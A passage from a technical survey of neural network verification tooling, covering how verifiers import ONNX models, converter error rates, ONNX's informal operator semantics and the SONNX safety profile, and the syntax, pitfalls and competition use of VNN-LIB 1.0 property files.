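| DeepZono, DeepPoly, RefineZono, RefinePoly | part of ONNX, or two formats of the ERAN toolkit | Python code |
| Marabou | part of ONNX, or Reluplex's .nnet | Python code |
| nnenum | part of ONNX | Python code |
| VeriNet | part of ONNX, or Neurify's .nnet | Python code |

Seven of the 13 verifiers read ONNX, but each supported only part of it, and not the same part. ERAN, the toolkit that contains DeepPoly and its three relatives, supported 22 operations, nnenum 15, and Marabou and VeriNet 12 each. One verifier could therefore reject an ONNX file that another accepted.

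People had to convert the ACAS Xu networks from Reluplex's format to RLV for BaB and to ONNX for RefineZono. Neurify's DAVE benchmark was in Neurify's own format, and its properties were built into the verifier. According to Shriver and colleagues, no other verifier had used the benchmark.

DNNV is a program that takes an ONNX network, a property written in DNNV's own language and the name of a verifier, then rewrites the problem in a form that the verifier accepts. It supported 31 ONNX operations, enough for almost all verification benchmarks of the time and for well-known image classifiers such as VGG16 and ResNet34. About 2,000 of its 8,400 lines of Python connected it to the 13 verifiers it supported.

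DNNV also simplifies networks, replacing rare operations with common ones that compute the same thing. One of its seven simplifications removes batch normalisation, an operation that rescales intermediate values. In a trained network it applies fixed constants to each value z:

γ · (z − μ) / s + β

Here μ is a stored mean, s a stored measure of spread, and γ and β are numbers learned in training. If the previous layer computes z = w·x + b, the two steps together are

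(γ/s) · w·x + γ · (b − μ)/s + β

which is another linear layer, with new weights and a new bias. For example, put batch normalisation with μ = 0.5, s = 2, γ = 4 and β = 1 after the first neuron's z1 = x0 − x1. The result is 2(z1 − 0.5) + 1 = 2·x0 − 2·x1, so the importer can delete the normalisation and double the weights. Convolutions work the same way. If no suitable layer comes before the normalisation, DNNV turns it into a convolution of its own. Verifiers such as Neurify and Marabou, which had no code for batch normalisation, could then handle networks that contain it.

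With these translations, the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks rose from 30% to 74%. These figures measure only whether a tool could accept a problem, and it may still time out. DNNV itself must also be correct. When a verifier reports a violation, DNNV confirms it by running the network on the counterexample, but it has no comparable check when a verifier reports unsat, meaning that no violation exists. A mistake in one of DNNV's simplifications could therefore lead to a false proof.

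Verifiers still support only some ONNX operators. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators in ONNX and says the platform's internal network language covers a subset of operator set 13. ONNX has since released newer sets. STMicroelectronics' *MCU*, the documentation of a tool that prepares networks for small chips, refers to operator set 27, in ONNX 1.22. The gap is smaller than it looks, because exporters can write files for older operator sets and many operators rarely change. But a network with a recent operator may not be verifiable until someone works out how to compute sound bounds for that operator. For a verifier like DeepPoly, as Shriver and colleagues point out, each new operation requires its own correctness proof, so adding one is much more work than adding it to software that only runs networks.

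### Why ONNX and not something else

There were several alternatives to ONNX. A PyTorch file often contains only the weights, with the network's structure left in Python code, so a verifier would have to run that code to find out what the network computes. The SOCRATES verification project put the network and the property in one JSON file. Shriver and colleagues objected that this format needs new conversion tools, and that checking ten properties of one large network means storing the network ten times.

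The Neural Network Exchange Format (NNEF) is closer to ONNX in purpose. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) chose NNEF for aeronautics and proposed an extension for tracing how a trained model is split up to run in parallel. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), which Pagetti also co-authored, uses ONNX, citing its wide use in both machine learning and embedded systems.

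ONNX seems to have prevailed mainly because it was widely used. By 2019 it worked with PyTorch, TensorFlow, MATLAB, scikit-learn and others, so a verifier that could read ONNX could load networks people had already trained. In the survey by Jajal and colleagues, 39 of 92 engineers used ONNX and only 15 used any other tool for exchanging networks. Nobody in these sources argues that ONNX prevailed because its definitions were more precise.

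### How often conversion goes wrong

Cordeiro and colleagues write f for the trained network and f* for the network produced by ONNX conversion, because verifiers prove properties of f*. If the product also runs the ONNX file, a conversion error doesn't invalidate the proof, though the accuracy tests on the original network no longer apply. If the product runs the original network, the proof may be about a different function.

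Jajal and colleagues studied 200 resolved bug reports about ONNX converters, half for PyTorch's exporter and half for TensorFlow's. The converter crashed in 56% of the cases. In another 33% it produced a valid file that computed the wrong results, which is the dangerous kind of failure for verification. About three quarters of the failures arose in the step that replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators.

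Bug reports show how converters fail but not how often, so the same team also tried converting 1,761 real models from the Hugging Face website that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions. Many attempts failed in Hugging Face's own preparation step. Of the 2,724 conversions that got past it, 94% worked. Among the rest, 85 failed in the converter, 46 produced files that ONNX Runtime (a common program for running ONNX models) could not load, and 20 produced models whose outputs differed from the original's.

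Randomly generated networks did much worse. Of 3,544, only 1,244 converted and loaded, and 320 of those gave different outputs after conversion. TensorFlow's converter produced 220 of the 320 faulty models, though only 263 of the networks it converted ran. The cause was hard to identify. Faulty and correct models used almost the same operators, but 312 of the faulty ones contained a short sequence of operators that never appeared in a correct one. Jajal and colleagues cite an earlier study by Louloudakis and colleagues, in which 10 of 36 conversions between frameworks failed.

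The 320 may overstate the problem. Jajal and colleagues counted any difference of 10⁻⁷ or more as a mismatch, which is about the size of a single rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic for numbers near 1. Valot and colleagues, at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, moved a network that estimates a helicopter's weight onto an embedded processor and found differences of up to 7 × 10⁻⁷ over 4,288 test samples. They considered this a success because their accuracy requirements allowed differences of up to 0.008, but Jajal and colleagues would have counted it as a mismatch. On the other hand, Jajal and colleagues tried only 100 random inputs on each generated network, so they could have missed errors that show up on rarer inputs.

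The helicopter work also shows that the deployed program can differ considerably from the exported file. Valot and colleagues had to modify their exported ONNX models every time before the tools that generate C code could use them. None of the open-source generators they considered supported LSTM, the operator the weight estimator depends on, so they rebuilt that network by hand in Scade, a design tool for safety-critical software. A proof about the original ONNX file would not automatically cover the resulting program.

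### What does Conv compute?

Even a perfect exporter and importer must use the same definition of each operator. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition precise enough to prove a program correct against. Their main example is convolution, which the documentation they consulted in September 2024 described in one sentence: "The convolution operator consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output."

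That sentence leaves out, among other things, whether to reverse the filter. To apply the filter (1, 0, −1) to the numbers (1, 2, 3), machine-learning software multiplies matching positions and adds the results, which gives 1 − 3 = −2. The textbook definition of convolution reverses the filter first, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. People who write verifiers know which version machine learning uses, so this ambiguity is unlikely to cause a mistake, but they know it from other software and not from the standard. For max-pooling, and for how Add combines tensors of different shapes, the documentation refers readers to NumPy, PyTorch or TensorFlow for details.

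The criticism applies mainly to the operators, since ONNX's rules for graphs are fairly detailed about names, order and inputs. Valot and colleagues are somewhat less critical of the operators, writing that ONNX gives each one a mathematical meaning, "more or less", but that critical details are sometimes missing. They add that ONNX records number types but doesn't define what happens when a result doesn't fit its type. For example, a signed 8-bit integer goes up to 127, so 127 + 1 might wrap around to −128 or stay at 127, depending on the implementation.

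There had been earlier efforts to fix this. *Sionnx* (2019) introduced a language for describing ONNX operators and generated tests from the descriptions, because writing reference versions by hand was tedious and error-prone. Such tests can show that two programs disagree, but only on the inputs tested. A set of ONNX roadmap slides lists a "clear and unambiguous specification" as a goal and proposes defining more operators as functions, which are small graphs of simpler operators. This also helps verifiers, which can replace a function with its graph if they have no code for it. The simplest operators still have to be defined some other way.

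### The Safety-Related Profile

The Safety-Related Profile group, a working group within the ONNX community now known as SONNX (Safe ONNX), has responded most directly to the criticism. Cordeiro and colleagues called it "still embryonic" in 2025. IRT Saint Exupéry, a French research institute, and Airbus lead it. *Dependable AI*, an account by Critical Software, a member company, also lists Thales, ONERA, the French research agency CEA and the University of Minho as participants.

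A profile is a version of a standard with stricter rules. *SONNX*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk by Jenn, describes the profile's aim as meeting industrial and safety requirements without diverging from ONNX. A file that follows the profile should therefore be an ordinary ONNX file with only one possible reading.

SONNX's *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* gives the clearest view of the drafts. This code repository accompanies a 2026 paper and covers a subset of operators, including addition, matrix multiplication, convolution and the sigmoid. Each operator has a document that explains it in words, in mathematics and by example, and lists any restrictions the profile adds. A formal version follows in Why3, a system for writing specifications and proving programs correct with automatic solvers.

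The formal version has two levels. The abstract level defines what the operator computes, without describing memory or loops. The concrete level is a step-by-step program, and the developers prove that it computes what the abstract level defines. They can then extract C code from the concrete level. For convolution, this replaces the single sentence with a definition that can be used in a proof.

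A second paper, which Critical Software says was accepted for a 2026 workshop, does the same for whole graphs. At the abstract level, nodes can run in any order that respects their dependencies. The concrete level fixes one such order, and the paper proves that this implementation is deterministic and correct.

The profile was still unfinished in 2026. Jenn's abstract refers only to "initial results". In *Élaboration d’un environnement de simulation d’applications LET distribuées* (2025), IRT Saint Exupéry offers an internship in which a student would specify and prove a further set of operators between March and August 2026. According to the offer, a first set already exists. A safety profile will probably leave out many of the 193 operators.

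Critical Software suggests using the proved code as an oracle, a trusted version that developers can test faster ones against. Verifier developers could test their importers the same way, by running the proved code and the imported network on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. For the small network, a single comparison at (1, 1) would expose an importer that ignores transB.

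## VNN-LIB 1.0 files as the description of the property, 2021 to 2025

By 2021 many verifiers could read ONNX, but most still expected the property to be written as code. The organisers of VNN-COMP changed this in their second competition. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021), they standardised on ONNX files for networks and "vnnlib" files for specifications. Entrants also had to supply a script that took a network file, a specification file and a time limit as inputs and ran their tool.

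Demarchi and colleagues proposed the VNN-LIB standard. The group includes Pulina and Tacchella, who produced the 27-hour proof about three neurons. They use the name VNN-LIB for the ONNX model and the property file together. Most people now use it only for the property file, which contains a query, meaning a list of constraints that a counterexample must satisfy.

### The small network's query

VNN-LIB takes its notation from SMT-LIB. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it as a subset of SMT-LIB's language for linear arithmetic over the real numbers without quantifiers. A query can therefore add variables, multiply them by constants, compare the results and join comparisons with "and" and "or", but it cannot contain "for all" or "there exists". This is the query "is there an input with y > 1?" for the two-neuron network:

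```
; can the output exceed 1?
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (> Y_0 1.0))
```

The first line is a comment. The next three declare real-valued variables, and by convention the X variables are the network's inputs and the Y variables its outputs. Four assertions then define the input box by giving each input a lower and an upper bound. The last assertion negates the property y ≤ 1. The file leaves "and" and "there exists" implicit, and the verifier checks whether there exist values that satisfy all the assertions.

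The SMT-LIB formula for the same query had five more assertions, which computed y from the inputs. This VNN-LIB file contains neither those assertions nor the name of the ONNX model that replaces them. If a `check-sat` command is added, an ordinary SMT solver will return sat, perhaps with X_0 = 0, X_1 = 0 and Y_0 = 2, because nothing in the file connects Y_0 to the inputs. A verifier that also has the ONNX file should return unsat.

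Forgetting a line can also change the answer. Without the upper bound on X_1, the input (0, 3) is allowed and gives y = 2, so the query becomes satisfiable. Some tools check for missing bounds. *TorchVNNLIB*, a developer's account, describes a program that converts VNN-LIB files into a faster binary format and stops with an error if any input lacks a lower or upper bound.

### Numbering the pixels

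The small network's input is a 1 × 2 tensor, so its two entries have an obvious order. An image has rows, columns and colours, and the query has to refer to each number in it. Demarchi and colleagues allow two notations for this. They recommend putting all the indices in the variable name, as in X_0-2-1. The other notation, which competition files normally use, numbers the entries in a single sequence from 0.

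The single sequence follows row-major order, in which the last index changes fastest. For a 30 × 30 colour image stored as rows, columns and colours, the entry at row i, column j and colour c is number 90i + 3j + c. If the model's input lists colours first, the same entry is number 900c + 30i + j.

Demarchi and colleagues also call their order row-major, but the formula they print makes the first index change fastest. For the 30 × 30 × 3 image it gives i + 30j + 900c. The three rules disagree about almost every variable. For X_500, counting rows and columns from 0, they give:

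| Storage order | Index that changes fastest | Meaning of X_500 |
|---|---|---|
| row, column, colour | last | row 5, column 16, blue |
| colour, row, column | last | row 16, column 20, red |
| row, column, colour | first (the printed formula) | row 20, column 16, red |

X_0 and X_2699 each refer to the same entry under all three rules, so checking the first and last values of a file won't reveal a mistake in the ordering. The printed formula is probably an error, since the surrounding text specifies row-major order and NumPy flattens arrays that way by default. But a developer who implemented the formula would build a verifier that worked on plain lists of numbers but put the values of every image in the wrong order.

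### Local robustness: any other class wins

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Erașcu, 2023) describes a typical robustness file. The networks in the paper sort photographs of traffic signs into 43 classes, and most of their weights are limited to +1 and −1 to suit devices with little memory. In the example file, the image has 30 × 30 pixels in three colours, the correct class is 38, and each colour value may change by up to ε = 10.

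The file declares 2,700 X variables and 43 Y variables. The last colour value in the image is 24, so its bounds are 14 and 34:

```
(assert (<= X_2699 34.0))
(assert (>= X_2699 14.0))
```

The other 2,699 values get similar pairs. The file doesn't contain the letter ε, because whoever generates it has already added ε to and subtracted it from each value. It also has no rule that colour values run from 0 to 255, so a value of 5 gets a lower bound of −5 unless the generating program raises it to 0.

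The property says that class 38 beats all 42 other classes, so the query asks whether at least one of them can do as well or better:

```
(assert (or
  (>= Y_0 Y_38)
  (>= Y_1 Y_38)
  ...
  (>= Y_42 Y_38)))
```

The list skips Y_38 itself because the alternative Y_38 ≥ Y_38 would be true for every input, and the verifier could then return the original photograph as a counterexample.

Because the comparison is ">=", a tie counts as a violation. Exact ties are rare in most networks, but Postovan and Erașcu describe a final layer that produces integer scores, which makes ties much more likely. Software that picks the highest score often takes the first one in a tie. If classes 38 and 40 tie, such a program still returns 38, even though the input counts as a counterexample under the query.

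### ACAS Xu property 3: "clear of conflict" must not win

Property 3 of ACAS Xu concerns an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In this situation the network must not advise "clear of conflict", which means that this advisory must not have the lowest score. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial, gives the input limits both in physical units and in the normalised numbers that the network expects. By comparing the two, one can work out the mean that the normalisation subtracts and the range that it divides by:

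| Variable | Quantity | Physical limits | Mean | Range | Limits in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_0 | distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 19,791.09 | 60,261 | −0.30353 to −0.29855 |
| X_1 | direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | 0 | 2π | −0.00955 to 0.00955 |
| X_2 | intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | 3.10 to π radians | 0 | 2π | 0.49338 to 0.5 |
| X_3 | aircraft's speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 650 | 1,100 | 0.3 to 0.5 |
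| X_4 | intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 600 | 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

For example, a distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791.09) / 60,261, or about −0.30353. The property about a distant intruder uses the odd figure of 55,947 feet because it normalises to 0.6. Someone who reads only the query sees that X_0 lies between −0.30353 and −0.29855, but cannot tell that this means a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet.

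With "clear of conflict" as Y_0, the output part of the file is:

```
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

A counterexample has to satisfy all four at once. The property requires at least one other advisory to score lower than "clear of conflict", so its negation is that none scores lower. The disjunction in the property therefore becomes a conjunction in the query, the reverse of what happens with robustness. Someone who copied the "or" from a robustness file would be asking whether "clear of conflict" ever scores no higher than at least one other advisory. That condition is much easier to satisfy, so the verifier might report a violation in a network that behaves correctly.

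Normalisation does not affect these four lines, because the networks use the same mean and range for all five scores, which leaves their order unchanged. It does affect the property about the distant intruder, which compares the score with a fixed threshold, so the tutorial replaces 1,500 with about 3.991.

The tutorial is also inconsistent about ties. It first expresses property 3 as "Y_0 is greater than or equal to at least one other score", which holds if "clear of conflict" ties for lowest. Its code instead requires that Y_0 not be a minimum, which fails in the same tie. The four lines above match the second version. In the tutorial's runs, with ten minutes per goal, the verifier nnenum proved the second version for both networks tried, while Marabou proved it for one and timed out on the other.

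### Splitting a query into boxes

Both queries are in disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "and"s, with only plain comparisons inside each "and". Property 3 has a single "and". The robustness query has 42, each combining all the pixel bounds with one comparison between scores.

One can put any combination of "and" and "or" into this form by multiplying it out, much as one expands brackets in algebra. Suppose a query allows inputs from box A or box B and counts an output as bad if it is above 1 or below 0. Multiplied out, it has four cases:

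- input in A, output above 1
- input in A, output below 0
- input in B, output above 1
- input in B, output below 0

The query is satisfiable if any of the four cases is, so a verifier can work on them separately and stop at the first counterexample. It must rule out all four to return unsat. The number of cases can grow quickly. For example, ten independent choices between two alternatives give 1,024 cases.

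Verifiers still work this way because each case then has the form their algorithms need. Bounding methods need a lower and an upper limit for every input, which a box provides. They also need linear constraints on the output to check the result against. If several cases share a box, as the 42 alternatives in the traffic-sign query do, a verifier can reuse the bounds for all of them.

*TorchVNNLIB* stores each case as two tables. One has a row for each input, giving its lower and upper bounds. The other has a row of coefficients for each output constraint, which is written as b + a₀·Y_0 + a₁·Y_1 + … ≥ 0. The line Y_0 ≤ Y_1 from property 3 becomes −Y_0 + Y_1 ≥ 0, so its row is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0).

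This form cannot express strict inequalities. If a tool converted the small network's query to this form, y > 1 would become y ≥ 1, and the answer would change from unsat to sat. The general parser in *TorchVNNLIB* instead rejects ">" as an unknown operator, which is inconvenient but safe.

A verifier built around boxes and output tables also can't represent two other kinds of constraint, although the notation allows both because they are linear arithmetic. The condition X_0 ≥ X_1 cuts the small network's input square in half along the diagonal, which leaves a triangle instead of a box. The condition Y_0 ≥ X_0 compares an output with an input.

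In practice, most queries are simple. By its developer's count, the 2024 competition had about 1,000 query files in 23 benchmarks. About 58% had one box and a plain list of output constraints, as in property 3. Another 24% had alternatives only in the output constraints, as in robustness queries, and only 3% needed the general parser. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* describes the 2025 specifications similarly, as disjunctions over conjunctions for both inputs and outputs.

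*Verifying a specification*, part of the manual for the property language Vehicle, says that verifiers often do not support disjunction (conditions joined by "or"), so a single property may need many queries. CAISAR's tutorial says that Marabou does not support disjunction, so CAISAR splits the formula and combines the results.

### How the competition used the files

A VNN-COMP benchmark consists of ONNX files, VNN-LIB files and a list that combines them into instances. Each line of the list names a network, a query and a time limit in seconds, for example:

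```
small.onnx, output_above_1.vnnlib, 60
```

Because the query doesn't name its network, this line is the only record of which two files belong together. Omitting the name lets one file for property 3 serve many ACAS Xu networks, but it also lets someone combine the wrong files as long as the numbers of inputs and outputs match. All 45 ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and five outputs.

Whoever proposes a benchmark also sets its time limits, which in 2025 could total at most six hours per benchmark. Postovan and Erașcu had the same six-hour maximum in 2023. They used three networks, three images per network and five values of ε, which gave 45 query files with a time limit of 480 seconds each.

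A tool that answers sat also has to write a counterexample file, in a notation similar to VNN-LIB. For the query y ≥ 1 on the small network it could contain:

```
((X_0 1.0)
 (X_1 0.0)
 (Y_0 1.0))
```

The organisers intended these files to contain both the input and the network's output. In 2025, however, some files had no outputs, and others had outputs that differed from those ONNX Runtime computed for the same inputs. The rules didn't cover this case, so the organisers ignored all the reported outputs, ran every input through ONNX Runtime and checked the query against the results. ONNX Runtime's results therefore define what the model computes, at least for sat answers.

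Checking counterexamples had a large effect on the traffic-sign benchmark. Four of the seven tools in the 2023 competition gave answers for it, and none of them proved a single instance robust. Their correct answers were all violations:

| Tool | Correct violations | Penalties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 30 |
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | −60 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | −80 |
| NeuralSAT | 31 | 4 | −290 |

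The 150-point penalty for wrong answers also applied to missing or invalid counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found more than twice as many violations as Marabou but still finished behind it. Postovan and Erașcu did not yet know why the tools failed on those instances, so it is unclear from the table whether the tools went wrong in searching, reading the files or writing the counterexamples.

### The case for a small language

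Demarchi and colleagues argued for VNN-LIB by pointing to other areas of automated reasoning, which already had shared problem libraries in a common format, such as SATLIB for logic problems over yes/no variables and SMT-LIB for richer formulas. They believed that these libraries, and the competitions that grew up around them, had contributed substantially to progress in those areas. They argued that neural network verification could do the same by combining two languages people already knew, ONNX for the model and SMT-LIB for the property.

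VNN-LIB 1.0 was more restrictive about the model than about the property. It accepted only 21 ONNX operators, partly to limit the standard to operations whose meaning was well understood. It excluded residual and recurrent networks until a later version, but the competition's 2022 benchmarks already included several residual networks.

CoCoNet is a graphical program built for users who did not want to write SMT-LIB by hand. Users assemble a network from blocks and attach bounds to its inputs and outputs. VNN-COMP's website for 2025 recommends CoCoNet to entrants, along with a Python library for reading VNN-LIB written by David Shriver, one of the developers of DNNV.

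A small language is also easy to support. A few lines of Python can print the bounds for an image, and a developer can write a basic reader in an afternoon. This probably helps explain why the format spread beyond the competition. MathWorks, which makes MATLAB, calls VNN-LIB a standardised format in its documentation and uses it to run the competition's ten ACAS Xu properties.

Researchers have also used VNN-LIB for networks that manage computer systems. SpecTRA, the tool in *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024), produced 30 specifications for networks that choose the quality of streamed video and one for a network that controls how fast a computer sends data. All 30 video specifications were supposed to hold at once. The researchers wrote a separate VNN-LIB query for each and gave α,β-CROWN ten minutes per query. Negating the specifications as a group would have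 given one query with many alternatives. The separate queries also showed which specifications failed and which only timed out.

### A standard without a grammar

Nobody wrote down the exact syntax of version 1.0. Roy and colleagues say that solvers have therefore implemented incompatible variants, which defeats the purpose of a common format. Published descriptions of the format differ on how to name a variable. Postovan and Erașcu write X_0, while the example in Roy and colleagues' paper has X0. Demarchi and colleagues say that the name must match the tensor's name in the ONNX file. The tensors in the small network's ONNX file are named x and y, so by that rule the query should use x_0 and y_0, and a tool that looks for a capital X would find no inputs.

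Parsers also differ in what they accept. Roy and colleagues' example puts the number first, as in `(<= 0.0 X0)`. This means the same as putting the variable first, but the fast path in *TorchVNNLIB* recognises a bound only in the variable-first form. A CAISAR test file shows the tool generating `(and (>= Y_0 0.0))`, where "and" has only one argument. Many parsers accept this, but the version 2.0 grammar requires at least two arguments. Differences like these usually produce an error message, so they waste time more often than they lead to false proofs.

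The lack of a defined meaning is more dangerous. Demarchi and colleagues illustrate the format with a network that controls a car's acceleration to keep it at a set speed and a safe distance from the car in front. The output should always lie between −3 and 1, and they express the property with constraints equivalent to

```
(assert (>= Y_0 -3.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 1.0))
```

In their description, the output constraints define the safe zone, and verification fails if the network can leave it. The competition treats the constraints as the definition of a counterexample. Under its rules this file asks whether the car ever accelerates by an acceptable amount. A perfectly safe network would get the answer sat, which counts as a violation. A network that always left the safe zone would get unsat, and the competition would record the property as proved. To ask the intended question one has to write:

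```
(assert (or (< Y_0 -3.0) (> Y_0 1.0)))
```

*TorchVNNLIB* makes a similar mistake. It explains a file containing `(>= Y_0 Y_1)` as a requirement that the first output be at least as large as the second, but the competition would treat this as the condition to be ruled out. Its sample program goes through the cases of a query and reports the whole property as verified as soon as one case is. For the traffic-sign network, it would declare an image robust because the network can't confuse it with class 0, without checking the other 41 classes. The conversion itself may be correct, since the stored tables are the same under either reading. But the developer made this mistake despite having worked with hundreds of these files, and a formal definition would have settled which reading was right.

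Roy and colleagues add that without such a definition nobody can prove that a solver reads queries correctly, or that a program which rewrites a query preserves its meaning. They also object that version 1.0 has no types. Every variable is a `Real`, although the network normally computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the user can't specify which kind of arithmetic the proof should cover. For example, 0.6 has no exact binary form, so CAISAR's tutorial writes the nearest 64-bit number, which begins 0.59999999999999997. In a VNN-LIB file the bound is written as 0.6, and each tool rounds it in its own way.

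### Two thousand lines for one formula

The mathematical definition of local robustness fits on one line whatever the size of the image. Cordeiro and colleagues compare it with a VNN-LIB file for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, which is "a couple of thousand lines long". That file contains 802 declarations, 1,584 bounds and the disjunction. By the same count, the traffic-sign file needs more than 8,000 lines. One of the 2023 benchmarks had about 150,000 inputs, which means roughly 450,000 lines even if most of the pixels stay fixed.

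The files are long because version 1.0 cannot refer to a whole tensor or define a name for later use. Changing ε from 10 to 11 in the traffic-sign query means rewriting 5,400 numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues also point out that a query can't refer to a dataset. People usually approximate all the inputs the network will meet in use by small regions around known examples, and datasets contain from thousands to hundreds of millions of examples. Each region needs its own copy of the bounds in VNN-LIB, so in practice people check only a small sample.

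Long text files also take time to read. *TorchVNNLIB* reports that, in the developer's own measurements, loading a query takes an average of 152 milliseconds from text and 1.4 milliseconds from its binary format, which is about 100 times faster. The same account gives 12.5 milliseconds per file for full parsing and about 23 milliseconds for converting an ACAS Xu file, which includes reading the text. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 152 milliseconds, which may come from much larger files. Compared with 12.5 milliseconds, the binary format would be only about nine times faster.

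The parsers themselves seem to cause much of the delay. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, says that the new version's parsers, which also read text, are between 2 and 1,000 times faster than those in some existing solvers. This too is a claim by the developers. Loading time rarely decides a result, however. The 2021 competition counted every run under one second as one second, and by 2025 the competition no longer gave points for speed. A delay of a tenth of a second matters mainly to someone who runs thousands of easy queries.

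### One network, one input, one output

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer only to one input tensor, X, and one output tensor, Y, of one network, and better parsers cannot change this. It has no variables for hidden neurons, such as h1 and h2 in the SMT-LIB formula for the small network. It also cannot compare the outputs for two different inputs, as the house-price property requires, or the outputs of two networks.

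Version 2.0 adds ways to declare several networks and to name hidden values. Before that, people who wanted to use a VNN-LIB tool to verify a property of several networks or of hidden values had to merge networks or add operations to the ONNX model until the property referred to only one input and one output.

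## Properties built into the network file, 2021 to 2026

When people build a property into an ONNX model, they add layers that compute whatever the property needs, so the query only has to compare an output with a constant.

### "And" and "or" as arithmetic

Suppose every condition in a query has the form "this number is at least zero". Two numbers are both at least zero exactly when the smaller one is, and at least one of them is exactly when the larger one is. A network can compute the smaller and the larger with one ReLU each:

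max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a)
min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b)

"And" therefore becomes a minimum and "or" becomes a maximum. The condition "(a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0) or c ≥ 0" turns into the single test max(min(a, b), c) ≥ 0, which takes two steps:

m = a − ReLU(a − b)
s = m + ReLU(c − m)

With a = 2, b = −1 and c = 0.5, m is −1 and s is 0.5, so the test succeeds because of c. If c is −3 instead, s is −1 and the test fails, as it should.

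Most other conditions only need rearranging. For example, y ≤ 3 becomes 3 − y ≥ 0, and t = 0 becomes min(t, −t) ≥ 0. The query for ACAS Xu property 3 becomes the minimum of four differences between scores. The traffic-sign query becomes the maximum of 42 differences, which takes 41 extra ReLUs. Some older verifiers accept only plain stacks of layers in which every value passes through a ReLU, which would replace a negative a with 0. The added layers can preserve a by carrying it as ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a).

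The rewritten query is equivalent to the original but can be harder to prove. Suppose a verifier has bounded both a and b between −2 and −1. If it treats "a ≥ 0 or b ≥ 0" as two cases, it can rule out each one immediately. In the compiled version, the maximum is written as a + ReLU(b − a). Interval arithmetic puts b − a between −1 and 1 and ReLU(b − a) between 0 and 1, so the upper limit for the maximum is −1 + 1 = 0. That doesn't rule out a value of zero, so the verifier has to start splitting. A verifier that directly supports ONNX's Max operator would get the correct limit of −1.

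### DNNF: the same question for every property

Adversarial attacks can handle networks that are too large for most verifiers, but they only look for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. In *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer present DNNF, a program that rewrites other properties as classification problems so that attacks can search for violations. DNNF can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. It entered the 2021 competition.

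The main example for DNNF is DroNet, a network that steers a drone. DroNet takes a 200 × 200 pixel greyscale image and predicts a steering angle S and the probability P that the drone is about to hit something. The property requires S to stay within 5 degrees of zero whenever P is at most 0.1. A counterexample therefore has P ≤ 0.1 and either S < −5° or S > 5°. DNNF puts the negated property into disjunctive normal form and builds a separate network for each case, so it builds two for DroNet.

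An extra layer at the front of each new network maps the range from 0 to 1 onto each input's original range. An input between l and u becomes l + (u − l)·t, where t runs from 0 to 1. DroNet's pixels already lie between 0 and 1, but for ACAS Xu property 3 the normalised distance would become −0.30353 + 0.00498·t. DNNF also carries the original inputs past the network and joins them to its outputs, so a constraint can compare the two. According to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, this allows relations such as y > x.

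The layers at the end check the constraints. DNNF does not use a minimum for "and". It gives each constraint a ReLU that measures by how much the constraint fails, then adds the results. For S ≤ −5 and P ≤ 0.1 the sum is

v = ReLU(S + 5) + ReLU(P − 0.1)

An image with S = −3 and P = 0.3 gives v = 2 + 0.2 = 2.2. An image with S = −7 and P = 0.05 gives v = 0, so it violates the property. The new network has two classes, with scores v and a constant 0. The property is now always that every input in the unit cube gives a v above 0, so an attack that brings v down to 0 has found a violation. The sum mixes units, since one degree of steering counts as much as the whole range of the probability. This doesn't affect whether a violation is genuine, but it may affect where an attack searches first.

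The actual condition was S < −5, not S ≤ −5. DNNF handles strict inequalities by moving the threshold to the next number the computer can represent. Shriver and colleagues acknowledge in their DNNV paper that the real numbers have no "next" number. For the two-neuron network, moving the threshold would turn the query y > 1 into roughly y ≥ 1.00000012 in 32-bit arithmetic. A verifier that calculates with real numbers could then return unsat for a network whose output reaches 1.00000005, even though this violates y ≤ 1.

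Shriver and colleagues compared five attacks and one random-testing tool with four verifiers, allowing an hour per run. In the table, a violation counts if at least one tool in the group found it:

| Network | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found through DNNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE, a driving network (two sizes) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| Digit classifiers | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

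The verifiers did much better on the small ACAS Xu networks, although DNNF still led to three violations that they missed. The table counts only violations, and one of the verifiers, ERAN, is designed for proofs, so the results don't show that attacks are better in general. None of the verifiers supported DroNet's residual blocks, so their zero for that network doesn't measure their search methods.

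In another benchmark, the property was that two image classifiers always agree. One had 62,464 neurons and the other had over 588,000. DNNF merged them into one network, so that the property could be written as a single-network query, and found violations. None of the verifiers could run on the merged network, because it contains parallel paths.

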